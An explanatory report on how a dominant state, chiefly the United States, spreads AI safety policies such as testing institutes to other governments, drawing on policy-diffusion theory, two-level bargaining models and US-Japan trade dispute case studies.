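# How pressure from a dominant state spreads AI safety ideas to other governments

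## The question, the channels and the institutions involved

Governments often borrow policies, institutions or ideas from one another, which political scientists call policy transfer. Officials deciding what to do about advanced AI will look at what other countries have done, and a more powerful government may also tell them what it wants. A dominant state can promote this borrowing because its lead in AI, the size of its market or its security role lets it penalize other governments or offer them benefits they cannot easily get elsewhere. In AI, the main such state is the United States. It has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, against about 15% for China, according to UN figures that Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) cite in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

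In May 2024, the US government wanted other governments to help build institutions for AI safety. As an AI summit opened in Seoul, the Commerce Department announced that it would help launch a global network of AI safety institutes, which are government-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI models and develop methods for testing them. In the department's announcement, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, Raimondo said that "societies that uphold human rights, safety, and trust" should write the rules for AI. In September 2026, under a different president, the US hosted ministers of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in North Carolina and pressed them to avoid creating new rules for AI, The Indian Express reported. Axios (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, quotes a White House official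 who said beforehand that members would come under pressure "not to set up new regulatory organizations to oversee AI development".

The requests were nearly opposite, but both were attempts to shape other governments' frameworks. The United States also had a stake in the first one. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that the United States should keep leading the network because the resulting safety practices would fall mostly on American companies. Two years later, The Indian Express similarly observed of the G20 meeting that American goals largely matched those of the biggest AI companies, nearly all of which were American.

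It is easier to establish whether Washington applies pressure than whether that pressure changes what other governments do. The answer to the second question depends on what a government adopts, how much of it, and by what route.

### What travels, and how much of it arrives

An idea here is a view about which risks matter, such as the view that an advanced model could help someone make a biological weapon, or that slow adoption of AI endangers a country's prosperity. A practice is something people do repeatedly, such as testing a model before its release. An institution is a body with staff and a mandate, such as a safety institute. The American institute's three goals in 2024 nearly match these categories: to advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices, and support institutions and coordination around them.

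Ideas, practices and institutions can spread separately, and a dominant state can favour one while opposing another. While American officials were urging the G20 not to create AI regulators, their own government was reviewing some advanced models before release. Tanner and colleagues explain that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its public release. A foreign government that wanted to follow the American example could therefore copy Washington's practice, including prerelease review, or follow its advice and set up no new body.

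Governments also vary in how much of a policy they adopt. In full adoption, a government adopts the policy along with the powers, money and duties that make it work. In nominal adoption, it adopts the name or form without those powers, money and duties. In refusal, it rejects the policy openly or lets the matter drop.

Nominal adoption complicates any count of adopters because it is easily mistaken for success. Public registers of the AI systems that governments use are an example. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) points out that a label such as "AI register" can cover instruments with different legal statuses and different ways of collecting information. It cites an OECD survey of 36 countries in which three had a mandatory repository of government AI uses and another ten had a voluntary one. Counting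 every repository would give thirteen adopters, although only three of those countries required agencies to contribute.

Refusal to follow a dominant state is easier to see, at least when there is a vote. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

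A request for restraint makes all three outcomes harder to identify. A government asked not to create a new regulator can comply by doing nothing, which it may have planned to do anyway. The European Union's AI Act, a broad law on AI, was already in force when the EU joined the G20 consensus in September 2026, so the EU's signature alone is weak evidence that it changed course.

### Two channels: councils at home and forums abroad

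One place where pressure from a dominant state can turn into policy is the advisory body, a council of experts, business people and officials that prepares a government's policy but does not decide it. These councils are a regular part of policymaking. The OECD's review of national AI strategies as of May 2023 covered expert advisory groups along with the bodies that oversee and monitor the strategies.

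In the domestic channel, a ministry asks its council for a report or a draft guideline. Officials bring in the international texts that their ministers have signed, company representatives describe the rules they face in other markets, and academics report what foreign testers are doing. The council writes a draft, and the government accepts it, shortens it or sets it aside. A foreign preference that survives this process becomes a domestic recommendation, which makes it easier for a government to defend in parliament and makes the foreign contribution hard to find afterwards. The council can also stop a foreign proposal, or keep its title and remove its content.

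The other channel is the multilateral forum. None of the main forums for AI policy can order an unwilling government to adopt a safety measure, though they differ in what they can ask for.

The G7 brings together the leaders of seven industrialised countries and the EU. They can commission common texts and promise to follow them, but they cannot enforce those promises because the group has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members" (French foreign ministry, *France's action in the G7*, 2026). Any influence lies largely with the country that chairs the group, which hosts the meetings and decides which outsiders to invite. As chair in 2023, Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *AI Diplomacy*). The United States takes the chair in 2027.

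The G20, which also includes China, Russia, India and Brazil, can agree on language but cannot compel any member to act on it. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, argues that the language still matters because national governments cite it when they act at home. That may be right, but the ministers' undertakings of September 2026, in the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), begin with "We aim to". Wording that ministers could accept without giving anything up may have little influence later.

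The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, can adopt Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain, and Recommendations, which governments are only expected to do their best to follow. Its 2019 AI Principles are part of a Recommendation with 47 adherents.

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and moved to Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. A summit can produce a declaration, but it does not bind the governments that choose to sign it. The network of safety institutes rests on one such declaration, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Ten countries and the EU signed it, declaring a "shared ambition" to develop a network and listing steps that cooperation "may include", such as creating tests jointly. No signatory committed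 to founding or paying for an institute.

The UN General Assembly can create panels and invite every state to talk, but it cannot legislate on AI for its members. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, exists to exchange practices and build common approaches, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended and that the meeting produced a summary by its two chairs.

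A powerful state that dislikes the existing forums can also start its own. Tanner and colleagues count 29 countries that signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. They also count 34 other countries that joined the United States in a statement on a pro-growth approach to AI, issued at a Washington summit on technology supply chains in June 2026.

The two channels meet when a domestic body has to fill gaps in an international text or a law. CSIS saw such an opening in Brussels. The EU's AI Act required the EU AI Office to prepare codes of practice for developers of the most capable models by May 2025, and the same office represented the EU in the network of safety institutes. American officials in the network could therefore help to develop norms, without making threats, that the EU might later apply to American firms as European rules.

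### The problem of inference

Two governments may end up with similar policies because one pressed the other, because both copied a third party, or because both faced the same problem and reached the same answer. The policies can look identical in all three cases.

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in early 2024, according to CSIS, and Canada and South Korea later revealed plans for their own. American influence would explain this sequence, but so would imitation of Britain, whose government describes its institute as the world's first. A shared need would also explain it, since any government that wanted to know what the new models could do required people able to test them. The United States announced the network of institutes in May 2024, after the Japanese, Singaporean and European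 bodies had appeared, so the network cannot have prompted them, though earlier American contacts might have.

Copying from a third party is common in this field. The EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN all use the OECD's definition of an AI system, so finding the same definition in an American and a European document doesn't show that Washington pressured Brussels. Text also moves from forum to forum. The G20's AI Principles of June 2019 drew on those the OECD had adopted a month earlier, and the governments at Seoul backed the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024).

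Comments by Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, support the idea that a shared problem leads governments to similar safeguards. She told Axios (2026), in *EU tech chief*, that the United States and Europe often arrive at very similar safeguards, the Americans through court cases and state laws, and that the EU was working on a framework for testing models before deployment. That week, American officials were citing European regulation as something to avoid, so pressure to imitate Washington's stated position can hardly explain the resemblance. But she also said that the EU was discussing the subject with its G7 partners, so some of the resemblance may still come from borrowing.

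Statistics on the policies alone cannot show why governments adopted similar ones. Das and Guha coded the registers in their study for the presence or absence of 23 kinds of information, such as legal basis or human involvement. For each pair they computed the Jaccard similarity, the number of fields present in both registers divided by the number present in at least one. Two registers with ten fields each, eight of them in common, would score 8/12, or about 0.67. If governments were copying the designs current at the time, registers adopted within two years of each other should be more alike than registers adopted further apart. Das and Guha tested this against chance by shuffling the adoption dates at random, and they found no significant convergence. They note that clustering would have been consistent with diffusion but would not have identified its cause. Identifying the cause requires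 evidence of a relationship between the adopters, such as a borrowed template, technical assistance, membership of the same professional network, or a record of why policymakers chose the design.

Different kinds of evidence fill different parts of this gap. Theory supplies testable predictions. Old trade disputes can show how a demand led to a response, because both are on record. Researchers can use cross-national statistics to compare governments that came under pressure with similar ones that did not. Shared wording can establish that a text was a source but not why it was used, which a council's minutes and drafts may explain. Comparing institutions' powers and budgets helps distinguish full from nominal adoption. The American reversal of 2025 comes closest to an experiment. If governments had built safety institutes mainly to please the United States, some should have lost interest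 after the reversal.

### Timeline

- May 2019: The OECD adopts its AI Principles.
- May 2023: The G7 launches the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park.
- May 2024: Ten countries and the EU sign the Seoul Statement on AI safety science.
- November 2024: The network of AI safety institutes holds its first meeting, in San Francisco.
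- February 2025: The United States declines to sign the international statement at the Paris summit.
- February 2026: A White House adviser "totally" rejects global AI governance in New Delhi (New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*).
- 2 September 2026: G20 ministers agree on the Carolina Principles (U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026)).
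- 14–15 December 2026: Scheduled G20 leaders' summit in Miami (Qazinform's *U.S. puts economic growth at center of G20 talks* (2026)).

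## What theory predicts about foreign pressure and policy transfer

Research on why policies spread between governments has mostly settled on four explanations: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) set out all four in *Introduction*, the opening article of a collection on the worldwide turn to free markets and democracy, so that researchers could test them against each other and against the possibility that each government had decided independently.

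Dolowitz and Marsh (2000), in *Learning from abroad*, had defined transfer more broadly, as any use of foreign knowledge in policymaking, whether voluntary, coerced or a mixture of the two. Lodge and James (2003), in *The limitations of 'policy transfer' and 'lesson drawing' for public policy research*, objected that the concept is hard to separate from ordinary policymaking. They have a point, since few ministries draft a technology law without looking abroad. For a question about pressure, whether officials borrowed something matters less than whether they would have done the same if nobody had asked them to.

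### Four mechanisms and how to tell them apart

In coercion, a powerful government changes what a weaker one stands to gain or lose. It can threaten force or attach conditions to aid. Simmons and colleagues also count milder forms, such as a large country acting first and leaving others little choice but to follow, as when Mexico liberalised its trade after the United States and Canada had formed a free trade area. To show that coercion explains an adoption, a researcher has to identify who applied the pressure, establish that they wanted this policy, find how they applied the pressure, and show that the countries most dependent on them adopted the policy more often. Even this evidence can mislead, because theories of coercion usually assume that the weaker government would rather have refused. But Simmons and colleagues cite research arguing that governments often take loans from the International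 Monetary Fund because they want somebody else to impose the conditions.

A dominant state can change other countries' policies through competition, without demanding anything. Governments that compete for the same investors or export customers watch each other, and when one cuts a tax or drops a rule, the others have a reason to follow. After the United States changed its corporate taxes in 1986, the rich countries that followed most closely were those with similar, loosely coordinated market economies. Duane Swank, a contributor to the collection, attributes this to competition with the United States for investment.

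Learning changes what officials believe. In the textbook model, officials start with a rough estimate of how well a policy works and revise it as they see results from abroad. In practice they notice the famous cases and whatever their contacts mention, and they can learn the wrong lesson. Chang Kil Lee and David Strang found that rich countries cutting public employment in the 1980s and 1990s acted on evidence that cuts helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped it.

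Emulation can look like learning from the outside, but officials who emulate are copying a government they respect rather than a result. Shipan and Volden (2008) call this imitation in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* and compare it to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did. Learning is more like seeing somebody touch a hot burner and keeping away from it.

Shipan and Volden also separated the mechanisms statistically. They followed the 675 largest cities in the United States from 1975 to 2000 and recorded when each restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, or young people's access to cigarettes. They measured learning by the share of the state's population already living under such a law. They measured competition by the population of nearby cities without one, where a restaurant's customers might go instead, and imitation by whether the nearest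 bigger city had acted.

Shipan and Volden found that a city was three times as likely to adopt a restriction in a given year if its nearest bigger neighbour already had it. But their estimate of imitation fell by more than half once they accounted for the other mechanisms, mainly because some of what had looked like imitation was learning. When they used other cities' policies from two years earlier, the imitation estimate nearly halved again, while the estimates for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. Smaller cities imitated more and learned less than larger ones.

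Their measure of coercion was whether a state had passed a law forbidding cities to make smoking rules of their own, or stronger ones, a strategy the tobacco industry had promoted. Such a law cut the odds of a local restriction by 94%. Washington made the same type of request in 2026 when it asked other governments not to regulate, but no country has the legal authority over another that an American state has over its cities, so the 94% does not carry over to the G20. This kind of pressure can also backfire if the other side has advance notice. When North Carolina gave its localities three months to act before its ban on new local rules took effect, they passed 89 regulations, compared with 16 in all the time before.

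Each mechanism should produce a different pattern of adoption. The smoking study supports the entries below on how long emulation and learning last. The entries on what happens when a sponsor loses interest are deductions from how each mechanism works.

| Mechanism | Timing | Who adopts first | What they copy | If the sponsor loses interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Soon after a threat or offer, or just before its deadline | Governments most dependent on the sponsor | The parts the sponsor can check | New adoptions stop, and policies without local support lapse |
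| Competition | After a rival for the same investment or customers moves | Close economic rivals | Provisions that affect costs or market access | Little changes while rivals keep the policy |
| Learning | After results are known, possibly years later | Governments with the staff to judge the evidence | The parts that worked, with adjustments | Little changes unless new results are bad |
| Emulation | Quickly after an admired government acts, then fading | Governments that look up to it | Names, visible forms, whole passages of text | Adoption slows if the sponsor was the model, and existing forms stay in place |

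The last column needs two qualifications. A safety institute founded under pressure soon has employees, a budget and companies used to working with it, and any of these may keep it open after the pressure ends. Its survival is therefore weaker evidence against coercion than new governments continuing to found institutes would be. Also, a sponsor that reverses its position, as the United States did in 2025, creates pressure in the opposite direction. If coercion had been at work and the new pressure was as strong as the old, the most dependent governments should have been the first to drop or rename their institutes.

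Coercion fits awkwardly among the mechanisms by which policies spread. Gilardi (2016) names only learning, emulation and competition as the mechanisms on which researchers agree. Knowing what other governments did is often enough to explain how those three work in a given case, but explaining why a threat succeeded requires looking at the politics inside the country that received it.

### The two-level game

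Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described a national leader as sitting at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with ministries, parties, interest groups and the leader's own advisers. Any deal has to be acceptable at both. Putnam called the set of all international agreements that the domestic side would accept its "win-set". Acceptance may be a vote in parliament or a ministry's willingness to carry out what the leader signed.

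Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. Suppose the strictness of an AI testing rule runs from 0 to 10. A foreign government will accept 4 or above, and the home parliament will accept 6 or below, so the deal will fall between 4 and 6. If parliament lowers its limit to 5, the home negotiator gets a laxer rule by truthfully saying that nothing stricter would pass. If parliament lowers it to 3, there is no deal. A smaller win-set therefore helps a negotiator in bargaining, unless it is so small that it prevents agreement.

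Outside pressure can enlarge the win-set in several ways, most directly by making the absence of a deal worse for domestic players. They have to compare a proposal with what happens if they reject it, not with the agreement they would have written themselves. Putnam illustrates this with two possible deals, A and B. Of the domestic players, 45% rank A first, no deal second and B last. Another 45% rank B first, no deal second and A last. The remaining 10% prefer B to A and either one to no deal. In a purely domestic contest, B beats A by 55 to 45. But if the foreign government will sign only A, then 55% prefer A to nothing, and A passes. A divided government can therefore be easier to move than a united one. If 90% had ranked A first and B below no deal, B would have had no chance, even as the only deal on offer.

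Putnam's main case is the Bonn summit of 1978, where Germany promised extra public spending or tax cuts worth 1% of national income, Japan promised to pursue 7% growth, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices. Each government did what other governments were demanding and a minority within it already wanted. In Japan, the trade ministry and its business allies used American pressure as an argument against the finance ministry. One finance ministry insider later attributed the result 70% to foreign pressure and 30% to internal politics, while a trade ministry official guessed fifty-fifty. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant in public about a policy he privately favoured. American negotiators sometimes invited foreigners to press Washington harder about oil.

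Putnam concluded that the foreign pressure was necessary but would have failed without these domestic allies. The claim that it was necessary is a judgement, because no one can observe what would have happened in 1978 without the summit, but the participants' own accounts support it.

Putnam also described "reverberation", in which a message from abroad changes opinion at home. It may persuade the undecided or encourage a minority that had given up. It can also provoke a backlash and shrink the win-set, particularly when the public sees the foreign government as an adversary. Putnam thought backlash was less common, because governments tend to avoid public pressure when they expect it to backfire. If so, studies of open pressure will overstate its effectiveness, because they miss many of the cases in which it would have failed.

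Pressure can also work by adding something to the bargain, which Putnam called synergistic linkage. A domestic majority may oppose a policy, but some of its members would switch sides in return for something else, such as more export jobs. Their own government may be unable to create those jobs, but a foreign government can by opening its market. The policy can then pass without anyone's preferences changing.

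The same model also explains why a government might break a promise it meant to keep. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as distinct from cheating. In the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to approve the change. Similarly, a leader may sign a declaration on AI safety intending to carry it out, then fail to get the money from a finance ministry. Observers abroad would find it hard to distinguish this from adoption that was only ever meant to be nominal.

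### Changing who decides and what they are deciding

In Putnam's account, foreign negotiators mostly try to influence what domestic players want or can get. Schoppa (1993), in *Two-level games and bargaining outcomes*, added two strategies that change the decision itself, based on a set of trade talks in which the United States put heavy pressure on Japan. The Japanese word for such pressure is *gaiatsu*, used especially for pressure from Washington.

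In participation expansion, foreign pressure brings new people into a decision that a small privileged group used to control. Schoppa argues that this is most likely to work when few people took part beforehand and when support for the foreign demand already exists outside that group. Without such support, a wider debate only adds opponents. In alternative specification, the foreign government influences which options officials consider, and it has the best chance when it can attach its proposal to a problem that people in the target country already recognise. For example, a country already worried about cyberattacks on its hospitals may welcome a proposal to test advanced AI models, but a demand for the same tests will probably fail if the only reason given is that Washington wants them.

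An advisory body suits both strategies. A ministry can widen participation by giving council seats to computer scientists, consumer groups or foreign companies, often without changing any law. The council's report then has to state a problem and recommend a response, which creates an opportunity for alternative specification. Putnam describes a related use of such bodies in the United States, where a 1974 trade act set up committees of business representatives to advise on negotiations. The committees in effect co-opted interest groups by exposing them directly to the implications of their own demands.

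If a council's members expect to reach consensus, though, each member nearly has a veto, and Putnam thought that Japan's preference for broad consensus made its win-set smaller. A ministry that picks the members can also fill the new seats with people who agree with it, which widens participation in name only. And if a council was already broad and open, Schoppa's reasoning gives little reason to expect that adding members will change much.

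Leheny sets out two readings of gaiatsu, or foreign pressure, that a council's records might help to distinguish. In one, Japan is a "reactive state" whose politics stay stuck until foreign pressure breaks the deadlock. In the other, Japanese actors use the pressure for their own ends. If the second is right, someone in Tokyo should have been arguing for the policy before the Americans asked for it.

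### An illustration: the ministry with a veto

Suppose an industry ministry can veto a new AI safety institute. To use illustrative numbers, full adoption would lower the ministry's payoff by 2, because it would lose authority and annoy companies. Nominal adoption, which means a name and a website, would lower the payoff by 0.5. Refusal would leave it unchanged, so the ministry refuses. A foreign government, the sponsor, then threatens a penalty that would lower the ministry's payoff by 3.

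| Situation | Cost of refusal | Cost of nominal adoption | Cost of full adoption | Ministry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | Refusal |
| Threat of 3; sponsor cannot detect nominal adoption | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | Nominal adoption |
| Threat of 3; sponsor detects and punishes nominal adoption | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | Full adoption |
| Threat of 10; sponsor cannot detect nominal adoption | 10 | 0.5 | 2 | Nominal adoption |
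| Threat of 1; sponsor detects and punishes nominal adoption | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Refusal |

With the threat of 3, refusal becomes the worst choice, and the ministry founds an institute in name only. If the sponsor can recognise an empty institute and punish it like a refusal, the ministry loses 0.5 plus 3 by adopting in name only, and full adoption becomes its best choice. Raising the threat to 10 without better detection doesn't change what the ministry does. The sponsor's ability to observe what the ministry has adopted therefore matters as much as the size of the threat.

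Detection will usually be uncertain. If the sponsor has a probability *p* of noticing nominal adoption, a government that adopts nominally loses 0.5 + 3*p* on average, which exceeds 2 when *p* is above one half. With a threat of 6, the threshold falls to one quarter. A bigger threat can therefore make up for poor detection, unless the sponsor has no chance of noticing.

In the last row, which is less intuitive, a threat of 1 produces nominal adoption if nobody checks, since 0.5 is less than 1. If the sponsor checks, the ministry may as well refuse openly. A sponsor with a weak threat might therefore get a longer list of members by checking less closely.

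Simmons and colleagues also point out that monitoring and enforcement take more of the sponsor's resources the more the other side resists. Some requests are easier to check than others. An embassy can find out in an afternoon whether an institute exists, but it will struggle to learn whether the institute's staff have real access to companies' models. Washington's 2026 request that governments create no new AI regulators is also easy to check, but only superficially, because a government could still give the work to an existing agency.

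Foreign pressure can also affect a ministry differently from the country as a whole. A threat to steel exports may alarm the whole cabinet but not the official in charge of software policy, whose veto would then stand unless the cabinet overrode it. Putnam similarly argued that rewards work best when they reach the domestic player whose vote they would change.

This kind of calculation leaves out ideas about what is legitimate. In *The Social Context in Coercive International Bargaining*, Schoppa (1999) criticised bargaining research for assuming that only material costs and benefits affect the outcome. Officials who think a threat is improper may resist it even when giving in would serve their material interests better.

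### Accounts that put the cause elsewhere

In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), the political scientist Amitav Acharya argued that local actors largely decide which foreign ideas take hold. They choose ideas that can strengthen their existing institutions and adapt them to local beliefs, dropping what does not fit, a process Acharya calls norm localisation. His evidence came from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. Its members accepted the idea of common security, which they could fit to their own habits of informal consultation, and a new regional security forum followed. But they resisted proposals to weaken their rule against interfering in each other's affairs. Both ideas had foreign backing, so that alone cannot explain why only one succeeded.

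Acharya and Schoppa both give domestic allies a large part, but Schoppa describes foreign negotiators reshaping a domestic decision, while Acharya describes local actors reshaping a foreign idea. On Acharya's account, a transferred policy should differ in substance from the original and should have had respected local advocates early. The weakness of this account is that almost any edit can pass for localisation, including one that removes everything that gave the policy force. The local version's powers and budget help to distinguish localisation from this kind of weakening.

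Nominal adoption may not need a threat either. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt structures that people around them consider proper, then keep those structures separate from their daily work. This ceremonial adoption earns them legitimacy whether or not it makes them more effective. Governments seem to do something similar. Simmons and colleagues cite a study by Strang and Chang, which found that many countries ratified international labour treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but that ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. Simmons and colleagues doubt that the poorer countries were acting in bad faith, since those countries lacked the money to follow through.

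In the illustration, the industry ministry sets up an empty institute to escape a penalty, and inspection solves the problem. Meyer and Rowan would expect empty institutes even where no government had made threats, because modern states now have such bodies. They would also expect little inspection, because organisations and those who deal with them tend to assume each other's good faith. A sponsor that likes announcing new members also has reasons not to inspect them.

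Daniel Drezner argued in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that common international rules depend on agreement among the great powers, which he defined as the governments with the largest markets, chiefly the United States and the EU. Together they can bring most other governments along, if necessary through a small club such as the G7, but when they disagree, each recruits followers and rival standards emerge, as happened with genetically modified food. The argument explains why some forums produce only statements, because the members with the power to enforce rules want different ones. Applied to AI, it implies that smaller governments would follow the United States far more readily when the EU wants the same thing.

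A large market can also spread rules without an agreement, or even a request. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the seat of the EU's main institutions. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes two forms. In the de facto form, companies that have built a product to EU rules sell the same product elsewhere because a separate version would cost more. In the de jure form, other governments write EU-like rules into their own law. They may admire the original, have encountered it in international negotiations, want to spare companies that already comply with it a second set of rules, or face trade conditions that require it. The de jure form can therefore involve emulation, learning or coercion. While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively forecast both forms for parts of it.

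The de facto form works only for rules stricter than those elsewhere, because otherwise companies have nothing extra to comply with. A dominant state that wants fewer rules abroad cannot use it and has to rely on direct pressure, or on other governments' fear of losing investment to a country with lighter rules.

Suppose the United States presses two countries, equally dependent on it, to set up an institute for testing AI models, and only one of them has officials who already wanted such a body. This is where the accounts differ most clearly. If coercion alone explains adoption, both countries should build working institutes. Putnam, Schoppa and Acharya would all expect more from the country with willing officials, and Acharya would also expect its institute to look less like the American one. Meyer and Rowan would expect both countries to open an institute but give it little to do, and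 they would expect the same in a third country that the United States had never contacted. Drezner's prediction would depend first on what the European Union wanted.

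## Case studies of American trade pressure on Japan

American trade disputes with Japan provide an unusually long record for checking these predictions. By the mid-1950s the United States was pressing Japan to limit its cotton textile exports (Ito, 1993, *U.S. Political Pressure and Economic Liberalization in East Asia*). Disputes over colour televisions, steel, cars, beef, satellites and rice followed. Most of them left a record of a demand, a response and some trade figures, which is why political scientists have closely studied this case of a dominant ally pressing one government. The relationship between the two countries also changed slowly, so changes in it rarely explain why one demand succeeded and another failed a year later.

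Gaiatsu can also be useful to Japanese officials. Those who want to take a privilege away from farmers or shopkeepers can present American pressure as beyond their control, and Ito observes that nobody in government then has to take responsibility. When Schoppa asked Japanese officials how people reacted to the pressure, the word *shoganai*, roughly "it can't be helped", came up often.

### Five disputes in one set of talks

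A 1988 US trade law required the administration to name countries that traded unfairly and to demand reforms under threat of sanctions. In May 1989 the George H. W. Bush administration named Japan, but it targeted only three industries under the law. It raised its broader complaints about the Japanese economy in separate, less coercive talks, the Structural Impediments Initiative, which produced a final report in June 1990.

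Schoppa compared the five main disputes in these talks in the 1993 article and then in a book, *Bargaining with Japan* (1997). The same two governments negotiated all five at once, with the same leaders, balance of power and angry Congress, so none of those factors can explain why Japan gave way on some issues and held out on others.

| Dispute | What the Americans wanted | What Japan did |
|---|---|---|
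| Public investment | A commitment to spend a specific amount | Pledged 430 trillion yen over ten years |
| Large stores | Fewer obstacles to opening big shops | Loosened the procedure in 1990 and revised the law in 1991 |
| Land | Tax changes to turn city farmland into housing | Ended the tax preference for urban farmland and taxed large landholdings |
| Anti-competitive practices | Tougher enforcement of competition law | Hired investigators and raised penalties, but otherwise made vague promises |
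| Keiretsu (groups of linked companies) | Groups more open to outsiders | Surveyed the six main groups and left them in place |

The large-store dispute is the clearest example of how the pressure worked. Under Japanese law, a company in practice needed the consent of neighbouring shopkeepers to open a large shop. New openings fell from 1,605 in fiscal year 1979 to 499 in 1985, and companies often waited seven or eight years. Officials at the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) told Schoppa that they had long wanted looser rules but that small retailers were too powerful. Keidanren, the main business federation, and the government's Economic Planning Agency had both published their views on reforming distribution in 1988, before the talks began. The Americans were joining a campaign that Japanese reformers had been losing. MITI also bought off some of the opposition with a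 new subsidy for shopping districts. The reform moved local negotiations from informal councils that met out of public view to councils that MITI ran.

The finance ministry thought it had won on public investment before the talks started, because the head of its delegation had an assurance from the US Treasury that macroeconomic policy would stay off the agenda. But by early 1990 the rest of the American delegation was insisting on a figure for public investment. In an example of participation expansion, the Americans had also secured an equal place on the Japanese team for the Economic Planning Agency, which sympathised with them, by giving its American counterpart equal rank on their own team. Combining the issues also gave ministries a reason to interfere in each other's business. Finance officials who had never cared about shops now wanted MITI to concede on them, since that might spare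 the finance ministry a bigger concession on spending.

In the land dispute, two Japanese experts who had worked with the Americans as they prepared for the talks also sat on the advisory subcommittee that paved the way for the land tax reforms of 1991, so it is hard to say whose idea the reforms were. Their effect is also hard to judge. Marcus Noland, an American economist, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *New Trade Pact Has Aided Japan More Than U.S* (1991) that one bill "got turned to Swiss cheese". Schoppa, writing later, counted several new laws and one tax that went beyond what Japan had promised. Land prices fell, but Schoppa thought monetary policy probably had more to do with it.

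Pressure did much less to change anti-competitive practices. Some of Japan's promises, such as to "actively seek criminal penalties", were hard to enforce. A year after the agreement, the Los Angeles Times reported that Japan had increased its competition investigators from 129 to 154 and raised the surcharge on colluding companies from 2% of sales to 6%, though the Americans had asked for 10%. But neither the Bush nor the Clinton administration got Japan to end the practices.

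Schoppa attributes the difference to domestic politics. Large retailers, consumers and MITI all stood to gain from looser store rules, while big business probably had more to lose than to gain from tough competition enforcement. The American negotiators saw the competition regulator, the Fair Trade Commission, as a sympathetic agency inside the government, but its sympathy was evidently not enough.

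A government can let more shops open by changing a procedure, but enforcing competition law requires investigators willing to take on powerful companies year after year. An institute that tests AI models needs the same persistence, so the competition dispute may be the closer parallel. Five cases cannot establish this, and the public investment pledge did go into the budget even though it also required years of follow-through. The results of trade disputes are also easier to measure, because exporters can count their sales in Japan, while no comparable figure would show that a safety institute is doing its job.

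The talks also included Japanese demands on the United States, which promised to cut its budget deficit, save more and improve its schools. Schoppa found that neither side took this half of the agreement seriously. The Los Angeles Times reported that the American deficit was heading for $309 billion in 1991, up from $220 billion the year before, although a war, a recession and a bank bailout caused part of the increase. Japan's demand for a smaller deficit had support from many Americans, but Japan had no threat to back it.

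Glen Fukushima, a former American trade official, suggested that the two sides had colluded and that the pressure was partly staged. Schoppa replied that even if one Japanese faction had invited the pressure, that faction could not have won without it. The store law supports this reply, since MITI had wanted change for years without getting it. The claim is harder to check for the other disputes.

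### Hierarchy, legitimacy and trust

The five disputes can't explain changes over time, because they all took place at once. In his 1999 article, Schoppa therefore examined complaints under Section 301, the part of American trade law that allows the government to retaliate against foreign practices it considers unfair. Thomas Bayard and Kimberly Ann Elliott had scored the results of these complaints in *Reciprocity and Retaliation in U.S. Trade Policy* (1994). Using their scores, Schoppa found that Japan conceded more on average than any other major trading partner, including the European Community. Dependence on the American market alone can't explain this result, because South Korea and Taiwan depended on it more heavily than Japan but conceded less.

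Trade with Japan accounted for more than 75% of the extra sales that Section 301 agreements produced. Concessions on beef, tobacco and semiconductors alone were worth about $3 billion in additional exports. The pressure did not become less effective between 1977 and 1992. A line fitted to the Japanese scores slopes slightly upward, but the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Some concessions had little practical effect at first. Ito describes how Japan raised its beef import quota in steps but kept a government agency as the only importer. The agency would not sell below a set price, so unsold beef piled up in frozen storage. Shops and wholesalers could not buy directly from foreign producers until 1991, when a tariff replaced the quota. An American official who checked only the quota would have concluded several years too early that the pressure had worked.

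Schoppa argued that three social conditions had made Japan unusually willing to concede, and that all three weakened in the early 1990s.

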